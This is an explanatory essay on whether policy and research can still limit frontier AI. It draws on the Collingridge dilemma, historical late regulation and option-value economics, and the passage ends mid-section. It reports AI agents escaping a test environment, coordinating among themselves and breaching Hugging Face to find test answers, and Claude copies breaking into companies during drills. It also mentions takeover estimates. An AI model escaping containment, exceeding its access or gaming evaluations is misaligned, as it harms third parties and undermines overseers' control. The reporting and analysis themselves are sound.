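# Is it too late to put guardrails on advanced AI? What policy and research can still do

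## What the question asks and where things stood in December 2026

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best known came from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A guardrail is a limit on what such a model, or the company that builds it, may do. In the second half of 2026 the argument over guardrails turned to whether AI was advancing so fast that limits would come too late to be useful. Two years earlier, most people knew AI for simple jobs such as looking up information and generating images. By December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models were solving complex, multi-step problems without help, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

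### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is a very long calculation containing at least billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer gives the model a stretch of text with the next piece hidden, compares its guess with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of such guesses, the model can write prose and program code. Further training makes it useful. People rate its answers, or software checks whether it solved a problem, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Engineers don't specify how the model should behave in every situation, so developers find out what a finished model can do mostly by testing it.

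Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running the trained model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total adds up across millions of users. An agent is a program that runs a model repeatedly to carry out a long task by itself, such as writing code, running it, reading the result and choosing the next step.

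Control over an AI model depends a good deal on who holds its weights. Most of the leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission.

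### Two meanings of "guardrail"

People use "guardrail" to mean two different things. One is an outside rule that binds developers or users. For example, Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down systems that pose serious risks. The other is a technical limit inside the system, such as training that leads a model to refuse certain requests, or a filter that blocks them. Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI* gives a simple example, the suicide hotline number that OpenAI has appended to ChatGPT's output. The two kinds often overlap, as in the Kill Switch Act, which would legally require engineers to build a technical control.

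The Fair Observer essay criticizes the word "guardrails." A roadside barrier works because it and the car are both solid, and it has no effect on the car until they touch. A neural network, the kind of calculation behind these models, blends its numbers continuously, and the essay likens it to water, which flows around obstacles. This criticism is fair when applied to a filter that reacts to a single word, but much weaker when applied to a rule on companies, which can be fined or taken to court regardless of how their models work.

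In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University take this second route. They think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology, and they want legislation and company self-monitoring to govern how people use it and the consequences. They draw on several years of building DBOT, a system of cooperating agents that values company shares. One system is narrow evidence for a general claim about what is possible, but their distinction is useful.

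The remedies also divide into policy and research. A policy response is action by governments, or a commitment that companies make to them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has proposed one modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. He wants companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence, before release, that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. A research response is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems safe and to show that they are. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a monitor reads that text for signs of trouble.

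### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff found an intruder in part of their systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not yet know which model had powered the agents, and it had reported the intrusion to the police.

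Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that they had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and had searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. One was an unreleased system running without its standard safety filters. The agents are known to have accessed only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

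Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, described growing calls for a fuller account of the breach. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that it was working on an outside assessment with METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study the behaviour of AI systems. Their findings came out in late August. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built themselves. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that 688 agents joined the attack. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside the test they were supposed to be taking, but with few exceptions they still took part. The testers had mistakenly given them tasks with no solution.

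The defenders also used AI. Hugging Face's staff ran a model over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task they estimated usually takes days. The commercial models they tried first refused because the providers' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Built-in guardrails thus hindered the victim's investigation, while the attacking agents operated without such limits. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

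This single laboratory accident is a poor guide to how products behave in ordinary use, because the filters were missing and the tasks were impossible. It also doesn't show when humans would lose control. It is better evidence about containment, which developers need in order to test the next model at all. Newsbeast mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic and from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* reports that three copies of Anthropic's model Claude broke into real companies during safety drills, and that the company discovered this only after going through 141,006 test runs. Three in 141,006 is rare, but it is less reassuring that nobody noticed the break-ins at the time.

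The incident gave legislators in Washington an actual example of a risk that had been hypothetical. Lieu said it showed how fast some AI risks can go from imagined to real. OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot" and promised, among other things, to put more resources into chain-of-thought monitoring.

### The answers on offer

In September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Several states have begun to pass their own laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AP lists the proposals in circulation as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting, transparency rules and a kill switch. There is no agreement yet on which could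 pass. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast".

Some people want governments to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) because, he argues, no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The title of his later essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), gives his view of the timing. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain first ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states behind a global ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced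 a bill that, Common Dreams reports, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

Others mainly want a halt. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants all frontier development to stop so that a slow-moving Congress has time to write good law. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, ask for less. In Axios' *First look* (2026), they propose delaying superintelligence and spreading its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace, starting with outside evaluators working inside every laboratory, followed by agreed limits on speed.

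Jim VandeHei, co-founder of the news site Axios, answered the question most directly. He wrote in *Behind the Curtain* on 12 September that "It's not too late" (VandeHei, 2026). He called for a governing body with the power to review models and shut them down, and for a framework with China modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. He also warned that the chances of the worst outcomes would "explode", probably early in 2027, if nobody acted. He bases this on private conversations with people he does not name, so readers cannot check it.

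Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said what the alternative was or whether Meta would slow down. Fithian said the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China.

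Other people doubt the premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think drastic restrictions are premature. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies with the people who control the technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has attacked Hinton's predictions. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer and his decision to join 400 scientists in asking for a global body to contain AI. Trump has called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and argued that new rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead. Thornhill counters in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and lead regulators to overreact.

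### Hinton's estimates of the time left

Hinton has estimated the time left to act more often than most, and the press has sometimes confused his estimates. At a closed briefing in the Capitol in September, someone asked him how long lawmakers had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he replied, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which relays an NBC News report. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises a 6 October interview in which he gave regulation, safety testing and society perhaps one or two years to catch up.

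The 18-month figure that circulated in November came from a warning he was passing on from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within that time and decide what happens on Earth instead of humans. He put the odds of a takeover at about 50% if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had given a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years.

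Also in November, Hinton told the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control," as quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off*. He added that doing something about the risks would require a big effort. This is consistent with what he said in September, since people can be in control today and have a year to make sure they stay in control. In the same interview, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he predicted a "Chernobyl" for AI by the end of 2027, perhaps an attack that cripples the power supply or shuts down the financial system for a week. He thought people could recover from it and might finally pay attention.

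Hinton knows the technology very well, but he offers no calculation for these judgements and says he is going by his gut. The spread between one year and two probably indicates how rough they are.

### The literal claim

None of the people named so far says that it is already too late. But they are only about two dozen people, most of them American, speaking over about half a year, and someone respected may well defend the claim elsewhere. The closest to it is a Winnipeg Free Press editorial, *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026). It opens by declaring the genie "most definitely out of the bottle" and gives little chance of putting it back, yet its headline calls for guardrails at once. These positions are consistent only if it can be too late to undo a technology but still possible to limit what it does next.

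## What "too late" can mean

Whether it is "too late" depends on the aim, who is acting and what they are willing to give up. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it was too late to keep the agents out by the time the company published its disclosure, but there was still time to replace the exposed credentials. Hugging Face could not have switched off the attacking models, because it did not know whose they were, but OpenAI could have, because it was running them. OpenAI could even have ruled out a repeat by giving up such tests, but then it would not learn what its next model can do.

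### Four senses

Someone who says it is too late to put guardrails on AI may mean that control has become impossible. This is a very strong claim because it rules out every method, however drastic or expensive. It would have to rest on some physical or technical fact, and a single workable method would refute it.

The speaker may instead mean that control has become too disruptive. A government could probably stop frontier training on its territory tomorrow by cutting the power to the largest data centres, but this would harm everyone who relies on them. Whether that disruption is too great depends on how bad the alternative is, and both change over time. Control becomes less disruptive if there is a good substitute for the technology, and more disruptive as more businesses come to depend on it.

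"Too late" can also mean that controls won't arrive in time to prevent a particular harm. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce would be too late for an attack next spring but in time for one in 2031. Hinton's estimates of a year or two are about this kind of lateness. They could be right about a loss of control without applying to fraud or job losses.

Lastly, control may be politically unachievable. In this case, a method exists, its drawbacks are tolerable and there is enough time, but the people with the authority to use it will not. This can change within weeks, since an election or an accident can alter what legislators are willing to do.

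The right response depends on the sense in which it is "too late." Someone who thinks control is impossible should prepare for the damage, whereas someone who thinks it is politically out of reach should campaign for it. People often use evidence that it is too late in one sense to conclude that it is too late in another. For example, they argue that nobody can control AI because Congress has failed to agree on a law.

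### Three test cases

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model, and testers then find that it is very good at attacking power grids. Recovering every copy is impossible because nobody knows who has one. Searching private computers worldwide might find many copies, but it would be ruinously expensive and most democracies would never allow it. Other aims are still achievable. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which keeps it from people without enough hardware of their own. Grid operators can strengthen their defences, though defences that take a year to build won't stop attacks in the first months. A government can require tests before anyone publishes the next such model.

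When a model has finished training but has not been released, its developer holds the only weights and can test, restrict or delete them. It is too late to decide whether to train the model, but almost every other option is still open. An unreleased model can already do harm, as one did at Hugging Face, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover that risk. Whether it is too late also depends on who has to act. The company could act within the hour, while a regulator who does not know that the model exists can do nothing. Deleting the model would not stop a competitor from training a similar one.

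The third case is a ban that a legislature passes after a first disaster. It comes too late for the victims, and for everyone else too if the disaster leaves people unable to act. They would recover from the week-long power cut that Hinton has imagined, but not from the takeover that Christiano fears. A disaster would probably make it politically easier to act. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. His examples are the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That claim is a little strong, since he also cites the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a case of swift action. Still, anyone who plans to wait for a disaster is assuming that the first one will be small. A ban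 on developers would also not remove model weights that had already been published.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known explanation of why control tends to come late is from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. Its information half is that young technologies are easy to change, but nobody knows enough about their effects to justify changing them. Its power half is that mature technologies are hard to change, even though their effects are plain. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

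Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see both, and by then it was hard to change anything. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the dilemma as a formal argument:

- One tries to control a technology either early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
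- The early attempt fails because the predictions are unreliable.
- The late attempt fails because the technology has become rigid.
- Therefore the attempt fails either way.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true. Collingridge's wording is milder than Croy's. "Costly and slow" describes control that is possible but too expensive, or too late for a particular harm. Collingridge did think, however, that control was fairly often impossible.

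In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson checks the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation. He concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that experience refutes the extreme version, in which control always fails. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, so chemists know how its exhaust will behave before anyone drives the car. Most of the big successes he reviews involved familiar harms like this. Regulators had much more trouble when scientists first had to discover how the harm came about, as with smog from car exhaust in the 1950s or the build-up of pesticides in animals in the 1960s.

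AI poses risks of both types. An agent that steals credentials does familiar damage, which security staff know a good deal about. A model that deceived its testers to avoid being changed would do something no earlier machine could, and regulators would have much less knowledge to draw on.

Civil nuclear power is hard to reconcile with the claim that late control fails. According to Parson, Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology, but Parson himself judges its safety record a remarkable success. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and the estimate Parson uses projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, though such estimates vary widely. Operators could not calculate the risks precisely,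 but they managed them because there were few plants, run by skilled organisations with several layers of backup, and because hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are very rare.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He expected people to make mistakes, so he wanted them to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and soon repair the limited damage it does. Genus and Stirling explain that planners who follow this advice keep several technical options open, avoid projects that sink a lot of money at the start, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones with long lead times and special infrastructure. These planners give up some economies of scale.

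Collingridge also described how planners trap themselves in what he called the hedging circle. Energy companies build extra power stations in case demand grows. Customers then adjust to the plentiful supply, demand does grow, and the forecast appears to have been right. Competition makes the trap worse when every rival tries to perfect the same design and nobody explores another.

Frontier AI does badly by these standards. It depends on giant data centres, and the leading companies are following much the same path. If they build capacity ahead of demand, they could set off a hedging circle of their own. However, a developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model in hours, which makes it far easier to correct than a power station in that respect.

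Croy has a serious objection to Collingridge's remedy. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, because someone has to pay for monitoring and spare options, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody foresaw. Following Collingridge's advice therefore takes some of the foresight he said people lack. If they knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer one path to another. Croy would settle for ensuring that some of the options under development are easy to correct.

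He also points out that most technologies fall somewhere between completely unpredictable and impossible to change. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast the petrol car's in 1908. AI at the end of 2026 is also in between. Its developers have watched agents break out of tests, but they do not know what next year's models will do. They can already estimate the drawbacks of some ways of keeping AI correctable. Keeping weights private has little downside for the developer, but outsiders may lose by it. Hugging Face's staff, for example, would have been worse off without an open-weight model to help them investigate the attack.

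### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electric power grew from single machines into networks that covered whole regions. He used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of such large systems to keep going in the same direction. The essay *Momentum* uses the example of the airline industry, which needs airports that suit its planes, trained pilots and mechanics, and rules for sharing the air. Each part depends on the others, so changing one means changing many. People's careers and habits also form around the early choices, until hardly anyone in an organisation considers alternatives.

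The essay links momentum to path dependence, the economists' term for a choice that removes its alternatives. Americans chose private cars, built distant suburbs and dismantled their trolley lines. The dense cities that the trolleys served no longer exist, so returning to public transport is now much harder.

Hughes thought that a technology's course depends on social pressures as well as on what is technically possible, according to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). Reading notes on a Fandom wiki, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, quote him as writing that technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". The notes are second-hand, but the sentence fits what he wrote elsewhere.

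Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares London's electricity supply with Chicago's in the early twentieth century. Chicago had one cheap, unified supply. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so one person might use several kinds of electricity in a day. The difference came from a series of British laws, beginning in 1882, and not from any lack of engineering skill. The laws kept electricity companies within the boundaries of parishes and other local governments so that local authorities could regulate them. Lawmakers had acted early enough to shape the technology, but their rules made electricity expensive for Londoners.

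Some writers reply to Collingridge that people create entrenchment and can therefore prevent it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the dilemma is not a universal constant, because it arises from human decisions and institutions, and that well-designed regulation can deal with it. The *Momentum* essay also says that technology "is not fate but depends on our choices", but concedes that governments have trouble steering large systems once they exist.

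The reply is correct that people can change a system they made rigid, so "impossible" is the wrong word. But the change may still be difficult, and voters may not accept it. Americans chose their suburbs, for example, and the suburbs are still there. Eguiluz and colleagues also describe automated systems in welfare and credit that resist change once institutions have built them in. They reasonably take this as a reason to regulate early, but it is also evidence that the power half of the dilemma is real.

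### Technologies regulated late

Rules that come after the damage can still achieve something. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, in the Los Angeles Times, observes that regulation of technology almost always comes well after the public has begun to suffer harm. Hydraulic gold mining in California is an old and well-documented example.

Miners invented hydraulic mining in the early 1850s. They blasted hillsides with water cannons, ran the loosened earth through sluices to catch the gold, and let the rest wash downstream. The debris totalled more than 1.1 billion cubic metres and was a leading political issue in California from 1861, according to James, Phillips and Lecce. Mud as much as three feet deep covered wheat fields, and the bed of the Sacramento River rose 16 feet. Smithsonian magazine's *Turning Water to Gold* also records the mine owners' reply that regulation would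 ruin a prosperous industry and put miners out of work. The farmers made headway after a terrible flood in 1875, with support from the Central Pacific Railroad, a powerful company that owned a great deal of land in the valley. Edwards Woodruff, a property owner, sued in 1882, and Judge Lorenzo Sawyer ruled for him in January 1884.

Sawyer banned the dumping of mining debris into the rivers but left the mining itself legal. The ban was enough to shut down a hugely lucrative industry, according to Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011). The court later had to enforce it, fining the defendant $1,500 for discharging debris after the ruling. An 1893 act allowed hydraulic mining again for companies that held back their debris. A commission inspected their dams and issued licences (Nakamura et al., 2018). Hydraulic mining continued until the 1950s in the Klamath-Trinity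 Mountains, which the ruling did not cover (Malakoff Diggins State Historic Park, *Sawyer Decision*).

The rivers did begin to recover. *Decreasing sediment yields in northern California* (James, 2004) reports that their sediment loads in the lower Sacramento Valley were falling by 1900. But an estimated 3 to 8 million pounds of the mercury that miners used to collect gold had escaped. *Mercury from Gold Rush mining still washing downstream in floods* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) describes research suggesting that contaminated sediment could keep washing down for thousands of years. The ruling came too late to save the buried farms or prevent the mercury contamination, but it protected land that further decades of dumping would have covered.

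Five other cases show how much the delay can vary.

| Technology | When people knew of the harm | When the rule came | What it could still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic mining | A political issue from 1861 | 1884, court ruling | Land and rivers from new debris |
| US securities trading | Crash of 1929 | 1934, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Later investors, but not the savings lost in the crash |
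| Coal dust in mines | Black lung identified in the mid-19th century | 1969, federal oversight | The lungs of miners hired later |
| CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans | 1974, damage to the ozone layer predicted | 1987, Montreal Protocol | Most of the ozone layer, which recovers slowly |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1968, non-proliferation treaty | Limits on how many more states got the bomb |
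| Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms | Only suspected, early 1970s | 1975, safety terms agreed by scientists | Everything, since no harm had occurred |

Coal dust regulation had the longest delay, more than a century, probably because of cost and politics rather than missing knowledge. Generations of miners fell ill in the meantime, but the 1969 rule was still worth having for everyone who went underground afterwards. Congress took only five years to regulate securities. The SEC has not prevented later crashes, but it has succeeded in the narrower aim of making companies tell investors the truth.

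The aim of nuclear controls changed. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called for international oversight of the technology in the late 1940s. Officials who favoured nuclear weapons set out to discredit him as a communist sympathiser, as the Los Angeles Times column recounts. By 1968 five states had tested a bomb, and it was too late to prevent nuclear weapons from existing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the more modest goal of stopping most other countries from building them. A few have done so anyway. The episode shows that an idea can be politically out of reach in one decade and partly achievable two decades later, although the delay meant that less could be prevented.

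Recombinant DNA is the early case. Some biologists feared that an engineered organism might escape from a laboratory and spread, while others thought this very unlikely. The researchers paused certain experiments, assessed the risk and then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules. They could do so partly because they were a small group who knew each other and depended on public funding, which gave governments an easy means of control. The feared catastrophe never happened, but Parson points out that the scientists may have either handled the risk responsibly or gambled and been lucky. The case therefore shows that people can agree on limits early, but not that the limits prevented anything.

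### What made late control work

Four conditions recur in the cases where late control did some good. There were few producers, people had alternatives, the harm stopped or shrank when the activity stopped, and outsiders could check whether people obeyed the rule.

CFCs came closest to meeting all four. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so regulators did not have to police individual users. Those companies found substitutes. The harm took longer to stop because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the ozone layer kept thinning for some years after emissions began to fall. But the gases eventually break down, which gives the layer a chance to recover. Chesterman considers the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, though it took 13 years from the discovery, which is fast only compared with other treaties.

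Frontier AI looks most like these successes in having few producers. As Chesterman notes, a small group of private companies decides what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A rule aimed at them would have few targets, much as the rules on CFCs did, but a rule aimed at the users of published weights would have an unknown number, in every country. That is closer to firearms control, which Parson mentions as an instructive example of how hard it is to regulate either a versatile device or people's use of it.

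Substitutes are less promising. A technology is easier to control once engineers can show a workable alternative. Parson finds that advocates of control often lose the first round or two but do better later, as the harm grows more obvious and the alternatives get cheaper. An older or narrower AI model would probably be good enough for a lot of office work. But a company or army that wants the most capable system available has no substitute, because any other model would be less capable.

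Whether the harm stops with the activity depends on how the developer has released the model. If the company that runs the model switches it off, nobody can use it for anything new, but this doesn't undo earlier harm such as data theft. Published weights remain available after the developer stops, much as mercury remained in the rivers after the mines closed. Parson argues that letting pollution grow and then catching up counts as a success only if the environment doesn't collapse in the meantime. The kind of loss of control over AI that Christiano describes would leave no chance to catch up, and none of the late rules in the table dealt with anything like it.

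AI is harder to inspect than mining in some ways. When a mine in California was dumping waste, the river ran brown, and inspectors can sample the dust in a coal mine. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power, but an inspector outside cannot tell whether the computers are training a frontier model or serving customers.

AI is also hard to define in a rule. Parson, writing before the current generation of models, argued that "AI", like "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology", is a label for many different activities with different risks, so a rule on "AI" may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He notes that researchers easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. In 2026 this is less of a problem for a rule on frontier models, which are fairly distinct products of a few very large training runs, but it is still a problem for any law that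 tries to cover AI as a whole.

Rules are also not always the only cause of improvement. In 1959, flights in the United States and Canada had about one fatal crash per 25,000 departures. In recent years the figure has been about one in 29 million in the United States or the EU. Eguiluz and colleagues credit increasingly strict safety regulation, which must have helped, but engines and navigation also got much better over those decades. The industry also had a strong reason of its own to prevent crashes. AI companies have a similar reason to avoid failures their customers would notice, but a weaker one to avoid harming people who aren't their customers.

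These cases are also a biased sample, because every one of them ended in a rule. A fairer list would include climate change. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and by Parson's account it reached the policy agenda two to three decades after they had confirmed that it could matter. Effective control is still incomplete. Climate change does badly on most of the four conditions, because every country has emitters, substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive for much of the problem's history, and some carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after the burning stops. That fits the pattern, but half a dozen cases cannot establish it, and another writer could choose different cases and arrive at a different list of conditions.

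Of the technologies in the table, only recombinant DNA involved anything that could copy itself, and none could spread as a file. Mines and chemical plants took years to build, so even a slow court or treaty conference could act before most of the activity had taken place. The nearest parallel in this literature is the gene-editing kit, which was starting to sell for about $200 when Parson wrote. He thought this meant societies could broadly either step in earlier, during the research, or give up and hope for the best. But a kit still has to be mailed, and its buyer has to grow something with it, while anyone with a fast connection and enough hardware can download a model and run it the same day.

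## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Technologies tend to get harder to control as they spread, so a government that waits for proof of harm may get that proof too late to act on it, while one that acts without proof may restrict something harmless. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about whether to clear land that could not be restored.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

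The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose owner can keep it or clear it for farming. She knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information. If she keeps it for now, she will find out. If it proves valuable, she can go on keeping it, which is worth 320 in total, rather than clear it later for 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it is worth only 60, but she can still clear it and get 140. If she clears the forest at the start, she can never get the 320.

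Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that someone gains by putting off an irreversible step. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a difference between two averages:

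quasi-option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E stands for expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect if she learns the forest's worth and then picks the better use. The second is what she can expect if she has to pick without that information. If the two cases above are equally likely, the first term is 230 and the second is 190, so the information is worth 40. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns, but it is zero if waiting teaches her nothing. It doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

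It may also be small. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the forest.

In the AI debate, "wait for more evidence" usually means that companies keep building while the government holds off on rules. Quasi-option value instead supports the forest owner's kind of waiting, which is to leave the trees alone. For example, a developer who delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them next year, but cannot get them back once they are published.

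Restraint can cause irreversible losses too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, just as warming can't be undone. The same is true of AI if a delay makes a useful medicine arrive too late for some patients. So the theory doesn't automatically favour regulation. To apply it, a government has to find out which mistake would be harder to correct, and whether it will learn anything useful in the meantime.

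### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government thinks an AI danger is real with probability p. If the danger is real and nobody restrains it, the loss is 100. Restraint costs 20 and prevents the loss. The government can also spend 3 on preparation, such as hiring inspectors and passing emergency powers, and then restrain AI only if it gets a warning. If the danger is real, the warning comes in time with probability q. There are no false alarms. The expected cost of preparing and waiting is then:

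3 + p × [20q + 100(1 − q)]

| Chance that the danger is real | Do nothing | Restrain now | Prepare and wait, warning certain (q = 1) | Prepare and wait, warning unlikely (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 | 25 | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| p = 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10.6 |

The case for preparing and waiting is weaker when the warning may come too late. If the warning is certain to come in time, preparing and waiting is easily the best choice in both rows. If it has only a 30% chance of coming in time, immediate restraint is better at p = 0.25, and doing nothing is slightly better at p = 0.1.

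At p = 0.25, preparing and waiting is better than immediate restraint only if the chance of a timely warning is above 40%. At p = 0.5, that chance must be above 82.5%. Preparation is most attractive at p = 0.2, where doing nothing and restraining now both have an expected loss of 20, and a 19% chance of a timely warning is enough to make preparation better than either. It is a good choice for a government that cannot decide between doing nothing and restraining now.

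The size of the loss matters as well. If it is 1,000 instead of 100 and p is 0.1, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100, while the loss from restraint is still 20. Preparing and waiting is then worthwhile only if the warning is about 85% likely to come in time. This is why people who fear a takeover by AI are less willing to wait than people who fear fraud, even when they agree about the odds. The example overstates the loss from early restraint by treating the 20 as fixed, because a government that could lift its restrictions after good news would lose less.

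### The case for adopting AI slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage from misuse is proportional to the new technology's capability.

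Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, at an average rate λ. Every year without one is mildly good news, and the estimated probability μ that a disaster lies ahead falls according to this equation:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

An industry should switch to advanced AI once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the harm that would follow. The industries where AI is least dangerous should therefore switch first and the others later, with adoption usually speeding up once society is fairly sure AI is safe.

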